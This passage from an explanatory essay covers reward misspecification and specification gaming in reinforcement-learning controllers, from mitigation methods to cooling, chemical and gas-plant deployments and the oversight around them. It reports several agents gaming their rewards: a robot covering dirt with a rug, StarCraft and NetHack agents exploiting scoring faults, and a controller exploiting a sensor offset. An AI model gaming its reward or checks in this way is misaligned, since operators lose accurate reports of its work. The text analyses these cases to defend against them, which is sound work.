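With θ at 30°, training stops once the rate falls below half its maximum. With θ at 60°, it stops at 87%.

We can try the rule on the invented reactor by letting the controller choose among the 11 whole-number severities from 0 to 10. A controller that picks one at random each hour earns an average true profit of 37.5. The angle between measured and true profit is about 69°, so the threshold is 93%. Training shifts hours towards the severities with higher measured profit until the reactor never idles. The rate then falls to 78% of its maximum, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops training at a true profit of 41.6. Further training would raise this to 41.7 at best and then reduce it to zero. The rule avoids that collapse but doesn't find a good policy, since running steadily at severity 5 would earn 62.5.

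In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues could calculate the angle between the two rewards because they had set both, but a designer who has left out wear by mistake may think the rewards almost identical. If the designer assumed an angle of 10°, the reactor's training would stop at a true profit of 32.0, which is less than random choice earns. Overestimating the angle is safer but stops training sooner than necessary. Experts could help to estimate the angle by assessing a sample of operating conditions, provided they can recognise the damage.

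### Staying close to a trusted controller

Laidlaw and colleagues limit where the policy goes instead of how long it trains. They start from a policy that people already trust and maximise

proxy return − λ√χ², with χ² = Σ μ²/μ₀ − 1.

Here μ is the share of time the new policy spends on each combination of state and action, μ₀ is the trusted policy's share, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As before, later visits count for less.

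The penalty rises steeply when the new policy often visits conditions that the trusted one rarely visits. If the trusted controller spends 1% of its time above 175 °C and the new one spends 10%, √χ² is 0.9. If the trusted controller spends only 0.01% of its time there, √χ² is 10. Between the same two cases, the more common *KL divergence*, which averages the logarithm of μ/μ₀ under the new policy, rises only from 0.14 to 0.60.

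With rewards measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy, and a correlation of r between them, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

With r at 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.5 and χ² at 0.36, the true gain is at least 0.175. If χ² is 1 instead, the bound is negative and does not guarantee any improvement. The theorem also assumes that the new policy never enters conditions that the trusted policy never visits.

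Many methods penalise only the difference between the two policies' actions in each state, but small differences can add up. In the glucose task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Controlling the share of time spent in each condition addresses this directly. The table gives median true rewards over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Numbers closer to zero are better.

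| Training method | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The χ² penalty closed more than 80% of the gap between the trusted policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the epidemic task. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer who has only an incomplete reward can't do. The results therefore show what the method can achieve with good tuning.

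Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that policies trained this way still visited some conditions that the trusted policy never had. The neural network that estimates μ/μ₀ had received too little training, and training it more reduced these visits. They also developed a version that maximises the lowest true reward consistent with a given correlation, and it did better in the worst case. A variant for rewards built from known features identifies the features a policy neglects most, which would help in the search for odd behaviour. Its advantage shrank when the test included features outside the known set.

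Penalising a new controller for departing from a trusted policy also preserves that policy's faults. In the invented reactor, if the trusted controller runs between severities 2 and 5, the penalty would keep the new one away from the ruinous settings near 10. If the trusted controller already runs at 9, the penalty discourages the new one from moving to a better setting.

### When rare errors are very large

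The choice of penalty matters most when the reward occasionally contains enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the trusted policy and no improvement in true reward. This applies even if the KL penalty covers the states the policy visits.

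Suppose a metering fault sometimes credits a plant with false revenue, and the chance of a credit of at least X dollars in any hour is 1/X³. If a policy can trigger these faults so that credits of at least X dollars occur in a fraction 1/X of hours, it adds at least $1 an hour to its average reward.

| Size of false credit | Normal frequency | Frequency under the policy | KL divergence | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
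| $100 | 1 in a million hours | 1 in 100 hours | 0.08 | 100 |
| $10,000 | 1 in a trillion hours | 1 in 10,000 hours | 0.002 | 10,000 |

As a fault becomes larger and rarer, the KL penalty discourages it less, while the χ² penalty becomes stronger. However, the χ² guarantee requires the rewards to have a finite standard deviation, and errors with even heavier tails can break that assumption.

Kwa and colleagues found that two reward models for language systems appeared to have light tails, so the problem may not arise there. They also note that a bounded reward prevents it. An hourly margin calculated from limited flows and fixed prices is already bounded, unless an instrument fault can produce an impossible value. A power trader's reward can contain genuine price spikes, and capping it would reduce the incentive to supply power during a shortage.

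### Penalising known exploits

Once testing has found an exploit, designers can penalise it. Osei (2026) tested this in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, using a simulated robot on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin, one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy counted cells that didn't look dirty, while the true reward counted units delivered to the bin.

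A robot trained on the proxy covered two units and delivered none. Osei then added a penalty of 2 for covering a unit and for still holding one when the 40-step episode ended. A robot trained with these penalties covered none and delivered two of the four units.

The paper describes the new policy as free of both exploits, but its figures show one penalty and no covering, so the robot must have picked up a unit and never delivered it. Discounting may explain this, because picking up dirt earns 1 immediately, while a penalty of 2 that is more than 13 steps away counts for less than 1 at the study's discount factor of 0.95.

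Half of each training batch also came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and true performance fell back towards the original robot's. The penalty alone may therefore not have been enough. Osei used only one layout, so the result may not carry over to others.

The study includes an exact guarantee. Every unit removed from the sensor's view is delivered, covered or abandoned, so

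proxy gain = true reward + number of penalised events.

If a hard limit allows at most K penalised events, the true reward must be at least the proxy gain minus K. This depends on the list of exploits being complete. If there were a corner that the sensor can't see, the robot could sweep all four units there. The proxy gain would be 4 with no penalised events, so the formula would give a minimum true reward of 4, but the true reward would be zero.

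Penalising covering also makes the unlisted exploit more attractive by comparison. The StarCraft agents first let enemy shields recover so that they could earn points for damaging them again. After researchers fixed that exploit, the agents found their way out of the controlled area. The hide-and-seek agents first learned to run away across an endless floor, and found the faults with boxes and ramps after the researchers added walls.

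A long period without new exploits may only mean that the search was weak. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task is to reach a character called the Oracle. A new agent succeeded in 40% of attempts, mostly without making the journey. Instead, it ate a monster that caused hallucinations and waited until another monster looked like the Oracle, which the software recorded as a success. Dharna and colleagues report that earlier algorithms had not found this trick.

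After each fix, the designer should repeat the whole sweep with at least as much optimisation pressure as before and some new held-out measures. If the designer finds another exploit in every round, the list of known exploits is probably incomplete. In that case, limits that don't depend on the list, such as a cap on severity or a penalty for leaving familiar conditions, offer better protection than another penalty for a specific exploit.

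## Running the controller and revising its constraints

Engineers often discover missing constraints only when a controller runs real equipment and an operator sees something that looks wrong. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed public account of this. It describes the savings and the difficulties when DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane Technologies tried a learned controller at two cooling plants.

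### The cooling trials

One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In plants like these, chillers cool the water that circulates through the buildings, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. A rule-based controller normally selects which machines run and sets their target temperatures and flows. The learned controller took over most of these decisions, while the existing feedback loops still carried them out.

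Every five minutes, the controller receives 50 measurements and chooses 12 settings. Its reward is the negative of the energy the plant uses in those five minutes. As in the simulated cooling plant described earlier, the reward includes no term for cooling, so only limits on the controller's actions and on later measurements keep the buildings cool. There are 59 limits on actions, such as the permitted range of a setpoint, and 24 on later measurements, such as the temperature of the chilled water.

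At each step, the software generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the action limits. Ten neural networks, trained on data from the plant, predict the energy use and the measurements that have limits for each combination over the next 15 minutes. The software discards every combination predicted to break a limit and usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use.

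As a safety margin, the filter adds the standard deviation of the ten predictions to their average before comparing the result with an upper limit. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C). A setting with an average prediction of 44.6 °F and a standard deviation of 0.3 °F counts as 44.9 °F and passes. One with an average of 44.4 °F and a standard deviation of 0.8 °F counts as 45.2 °F, so the software discards it. The controller penalises uncertain energy predictions in a similar way, except in 5% of steps, when it favours promising but uncertain settings to collect new data.

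A 15-minute prediction is too short to capture the effects of some decisions. A chiller, for example, can switch on and off at most once every two hours, so hand-written rules chose how many chillers to run. The researchers gave the learned controller no control over the order in which chillers start and stop, which affects how evenly they wear over several weeks.

### Three months of alternating days

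At each site, the learned controller and the old one alternated daily for about three months. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It stayed within the measurement limits about as often as the old controller.

The old controller was a fairly strong baseline because the team had tuned it while preparing the plants for the trials, so savings at an average plant might be larger. But the trials took place between the hot and cool seasons, and savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, when a plant uses the most energy.

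The averaging method may also matter. Luo and colleagues weighted the difference in each band of temperature and load by the time spent in it. If they averaged percentages, an hour of low energy use counted as much as an hour of high use. For example, a plant that saves 20% in hours when it uses 100 kilowatts, and 5% in the same number of hours when it uses 400, has an average saving of 12.5%, but its total energy use falls by only 8%.

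### Limits that managers recognised but had not listed

The building managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they found it much harder to list every unacceptable situation in advance because they had never needed such an exact list. One temperature limit turned out to be a formula with six other quantities, some of which could change over time.

Luo and colleagues considered subtracting a penalty for each breach, but found it very hard to get specific values. A manager may know that slightly warm water is tolerable for a few minutes but not know how many kilowatt-hours that is worth. They also couldn't guarantee that future measurements, which depend partly on the weather, would stay within limits. They chose to filter actions using predictions and accept a small number of breaches.

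Some of the limits on the list conflicted. If one rule requires a flow of at least 2,000 gallons a minute and another caps the pumps at a pressure that delivers only 1,800, no setting satisfies both. Such conflicts sometimes left the controller with no permitted action, so the researchers had to work out with Trane which limits were necessary.

Other limits were too tight. The researchers regularly compared the two controllers' decisions, and several times found the old one using settings that the learned one would have chosen if the limits hadn't blocked them, so they relaxed those limits. In some cases, both controllers were breaking the limits as written.

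These checks find only limits that restrict the controller. A limit that is too tight wastes energy, which the meter records, but a missing limit may save energy and make the trial look better. Revisions based on these checks will therefore tend to loosen the constraints unless someone also looks for missing ones.

The old controller's behaviour is also an imperfect guide to what is safe. It may use a very low flow for ten minutes each morning while the plant starts up. If the minimum-flow limit were removed, a controller that minimises energy could hold that flow all day. Limiting how long the flow can stay that low would prevent this while still allowing the morning start-up.

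### Checking the predictions and the thermometers

At first, the networks often failed to predict how a change in settings would affect the plant. The old controller had kept many settings almost constant, so the networks could predict the plant's energy use quite accurately from the weather and the cooling load alone. They didn't use the settings, and ordinary accuracy tests didn't reveal this.

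Luo and colleagues therefore tested how the networks responded to actions. They took a recorded moment with two chillers running, changed the number to one, left everything else the same, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected. In the plant data, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of cooling). They collected a few dozen such relationships from engineers and past data. They then decided whether to use a new model mainly by its average error on these tests, even if its ordinary accuracy was slightly worse.

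They improved the networks' responses by giving each prediction fewer, better-chosen inputs. They also trained only on data from the learned controller because it had tried a wider range of settings, although they had about ten times as much data from the old one. Similar tests might have exposed the error in the wastewater simulator, which predicted that less oxygen would lead to less ammonium. But such tests can check only relationships that an engineer already knows.

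Some sensor readings were also unreliable. When a single chiller runs, the thermometer at its outlet and the one in the shared supply pipe should read nearly the same. At one of the plants they drifted apart, and the readings jumped when someone recalibrated the chillers' sensors. Some other sensors were stuck, and some used different units from the limits that applied to them. For example, an upper limit of 45°F would allow water at 20°C (68°F) if the sensor reported Celsius.

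In one case, the chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The learned controller set the chiller to 47 °F, so the supply thermometer read exactly 45 °F and the chiller did less work. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for a miscalibrated sensor. They are right if the chiller's thermometer was wrong, but if the supply thermometer was wrong, the buildings received water 2 °F above the limit while the plant recorded an energy saving and full compliance. A third, freshly calibrated thermometer would show which one was wrong.

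### Costs outside the measured boundary

The trials measured only energy use and compliance with the listed limits, so they couldn't show whether the controller harmed anything else. One of its strategies was to run the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could use less energy. This reduced the plant's total energy use, but the reward didn't include any extra wear on the tower fans.

The reward also excluded energy use outside the chiller plant. Warmer chilled water saves energy in the chillers, but fans inside the buildings may then have to move more air to provide the same cooling. An energy meter on the chiller plant would record the saving but not the extra fan power.

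Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, calculate how large this kind of error can be. In their simulation of five cold days in Indiana, a controller minimises the cost of heating one part of a building. It lets that part cool slightly, so heat flows in through the walls from the rest of the building. The controlled part costs $1.83 less to heat, but the rest costs $1.21 more, so the whole building costs $0.62 less to heat.

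If energy prices change slowly, the error as a share of the true saving is

heat flow per degree to the neighbouring rooms / heat flow per degree to the outdoors.

In this building the ratio is 90/45 = 2, so the apparent saving is about three times the true one. For a room with no outside walls, none of the apparent saving is real. Khabbazi and Kircher cite a review of 80 field studies in commercial buildings. In 46 of them, the new controller ran only part of the building, and none of the 46 explicitly corrected for heat from neighbouring rooms.

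Alternating controllers by day can't show which one causes slow damage either. It works well for energy because each day's use can be measured separately. But both controllers run the same chillers, so an inspection after three months would show only their combined wear. To separate it, engineers would need daily records of something related to wear, such as vibration or the number of starts, or they could run each controller on its own set of similar machines for a year.

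### Later evidence from buildings and data centres

In March 2026, Rawat still described the cooling trials as two live experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. Trane has continued to invest in AI control and bought BrainBox AI in January 2025. ESG Post's *AI pilot cuts energy use 15% at AWS sites* reports a pilot by the two companies at Amazon warehouses. The 15% figure is the companies' own, and the article doesn't establish that the system uses reinforcement learning.

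The trials grew out of work on Google's data centres, where Google had claimed a 40% cut in cooling energy. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics objected that the claim lacked peer review and could not be reproduced. Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one used in those data centres. Rawat doesn't count the data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because the controller might be ordinary predictive control. The two methods differ little for a system that predicts 15 minutes ahead and picks the best setting.

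Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) provide stronger, more recent evidence in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a controller on past operating data, then let it adjust the fans and water valves of air-cooling units in a working data centre. They report that it saved 14–21% of the cooling system's energy over 2,000 hours of experiments, without breaching the safety or operating limits. Four of the researchers work for a data-centre company.

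Their reward subtracts the cube of each fan's speed, the valve openings, and a penalty for warm air. For a temperature T and a limit ρ, the penalty is proportional to

ln(1 + e^(T − ρ)).

This equals 0.13 at two degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above it. The penalty starts to grow before the air reaches the limit, so the controller has an incentive to keep a margin below it. The reward omits the servers' electricity use, which Zhan and colleagues assume the cooling system can't affect. But many servers have internal fans that speed up in warmer air, so higher electricity use by the servers could offset some of the saving.

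In *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025) tested a learned controller for nine days in a room at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with heated mannequins in place of office workers. On mild days, it used an estimated 16.8% less energy than a rule-based controller, mainly by cooling the room with outdoor air and making the chilled water warmer. On a hot day, it failed to lower the water temperature when the room needed more cooling, and a separate safety algorithm lowered it after an hour.

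The penalty for one degree of overheating was about ten times the highest energy cost in a normal step, so a low penalty probably wasn't the cause. Guo and colleagues suspect that training included too few hot conditions or didn't reach a good policy.

They also measured carbon dioxide in the room, although it wasn't part of the reward or the temperature limits. Carbon dioxide levels fell on mild days because the controller brought in more outdoor air. In a polluted city, the same strategy could have brought in smoke or exhaust fumes, so which omitted quantity to measure depends on the site.

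*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* lists a few further deployments.

The cases in this 2024 review include a gas-turbine controller that the Dubai utility DEWA and Siemens Energy developed in 2019. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from real use lags behind the development of algorithms, and notes that performance in deployment has declined as conditions changed.

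### Chemical and gas plants

In January and February 2022, a learned controller ran part of a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. Yokogawa (2022), the control-systems company that supplied it, called this a world first. The plant, then owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials, makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators had been adjusting two valves on a distillation column by hand because conventional automation couldn't cope with sudden changes in the weather. The controller had to keep the liquid level steady and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible.

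The companies introduced the controller in stages. It learned in a simulator, and engineers then checked its decisions against past data, including earlier problems. Next, operators judged the suggestions it made from live data and entered them by hand. The companies let it move the valves only after that. The existing interlocks stayed in place, and the companies had planned how to respond if the controller malfunctioned.

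ENEOS formally adopted the controller after a test of nearly a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control and made no product outside the specification. A footnote limits the comparison to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the plant's total steam use may have fallen by much less. The release gives no quantities and doesn't explain how the companies allowed for changes in weather or production. It quotes a professor who helped to develop the algorithm and calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning, but it doesn't publish the reward, so outsiders can't check which costs the reward omits.

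The plant's staff give their own account in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, although the supplier chose what to publish. They say they can stop the AI and return to normal control whenever something goes wrong. Yet during the 35 days, operators called one of them several times to ask if they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't expected. Operators should be able to stop it in an emergency without asking.

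The two accounts also seem to conflict on the controller's robustness. The 2023 release says the same model could remain in use after maintenance changed the plant, but the staff's account says a new version began operating in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown. Unless these statements refer to different shutdowns, the evidence that the controller still works after the plant changes is weaker than the release suggests.

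A larger deployment followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers run the unit that removes acid gases with a liquid called amine. Yokogawa (2025) reports 10–15% lower amine and steam use and about 5% lower power use. These are the supplier's initial results, published while a detailed evaluation was still under way.

If the saving comes from circulating less amine, each litre has to carry more acid gas, which can corrode steel pipes faster. The release doesn't mention corrosion, but it would be worth auditing because the damage could take years to appear in the plant's accounts.

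### Returning control to the old system

At the cooling sites, the old controller ran the plant by default. The learned controller took over only after an operator turned on a switch. Control returned to the old system automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or had no permitted action left. Trane and the researchers could also turn the learned controller off whenever they were uncomfortable with its decisions. After a manual shut-off, Trane had to turn the switch back on.

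Requiring a person to restart the controller gives them a reason to find out why it stopped. If it resumes automatically after five minutes, the same fault can recur many times a day without anyone investigating.

The old controller must also be able to recover from any state in which the learned controller might leave the plant. Suppose the old rules for a wastewater tank start extra pumps at 6.5 metres, while the learned controller keeps the water near the alarm level of 7.2 metres. If the learned controller fails during a storm, the old rules may start the pumps too late. Engineers can test this in a simulator by switching to the old controller when the water is at the highest permitted level and the inflow is the heaviest expected.

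The handover must also happen before serious damage occurs. An hour's delay made a room uncomfortable in the Berkeley test, but the same delay could destroy the equipment in a reactor that can overheat in ten minutes. Hazards that develop this quickly need an independent safety system that has its own sensors and shutdown valves and that the learned controller can't adjust. If both systems use the same thermometer, one faulty reading can disable both.

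Switching off a bidding agent can be unsafe. A power station that suddenly stops making offers may raise prices, and a regulator may suspect it of withholding capacity. A better fallback is to offer the available output at a price based on its cost, using rules tested in advance.

### Auditing what the controller doesn't measure

Independent safety systems don't detect slow damage, so the operators have to look for it. They should record the condition of the equipment before the new controller starts and base the date of the first inspection on how fast the damage could plausibly progress. If a pipe has 2 millimetres of metal to spare and could lose 4 millimetres a year in the worst case, an inspection after six months might come too late.

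The measurement must also be precise enough to detect the change. Suppose a pipe wall normally loses 0.1 millimetres of thickness a year, and the new controller raises this to 1 millimetre. After three months, the loss is 0.25 millimetres instead of 0.025. A thickness gauge with a typical random error of 0.1 millimetres could miss this difference at a single spot. Averaging the loss at ten spots reduces the error to about 0.045 millimetres, which is small enough to show the difference.

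If frequent inspections are too slow or expensive, operators can restrict the controller to conditions that were common under the old controller. As with the step-by-step proxy updates described earlier, they should widen the range only after an inspection that could have detected damage from the previous step.

Audits should also cover the operators, who may be quietly correcting a fault that never appears in the controller's performance figures. A log of every manual override, with a short reason, can reveal a limit that operators know about but nobody has written down.

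### When to revise the reward, and who decides

The team should agree before launch on what will trigger a review. Otherwise, they may argue over whether each bad reading is bad enough to give up the savings.

| Trigger | First response | Possible revision |
|---|---|---|
| No setting satisfies every limit | Return to the old controller | Correct the conflicting limits |
| Operators repeatedly override the same action | Ask what they are trying to prevent | Add the missing limit |
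| An audit finds faster wear than agreed | Restrict or stop the controller | Price the wear or cap the settings that cause it |
| Product or energy prices change sharply | Recalculate the penalty weights | Change the weights and retrain |
| Someone recalibrates a sensor or changes the equipment | Repeat the response tests | Update the predictions and safety margins |
| Profit jumps without a clear reason | Compare independent measurements | Correct the reward or the faulty reading |

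The right revision depends on the cause. In the Berkeley test, adding more hot days to the training data might have helped more than raising the penalty again. If faster wear saves more than it costs, the owner may accept it and replace the equipment sooner. But if the wear makes a leak more likely, neighbours and workers would bear part of the risk, and the owner shouldn't decide alone.

Anyone on shift should be able to stop the controller without asking permission, but only someone who understands why it stopped should be able to restart it. An engineer can tighten a limit immediately if something looks dangerous, as long as the plant can still operate within the remaining limits. Loosening a limit should require approval from the person responsible for what it protects, such as the quality manager for purity or the maintenance manager for wear. A supplier whose fee depends on energy savings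 should not be able to approve loosening a limit.

JSR and Yokogawa divided the work similarly. Yokogawa built the AI system, while JSR chose the problems it had to solve and assessed its safety.

Every limit needs a recorded reason. Without one, five years later an engineer who has never seen the original inspection report may think that a minimum flow set to prevent corrosion wastes pumping energy.

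A controller that keeps learning also needs rules for routine updates. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day, so approval of one day's version would not cover the next. The practical solution is to approve the reward, the limits and the tests, and allow automatic retraining only within them. Any change to those three needs a new review and a trial against the current version. ENEOS staff keep their current model available while they develop a new one, so they can return to it if the new one doesn't work.
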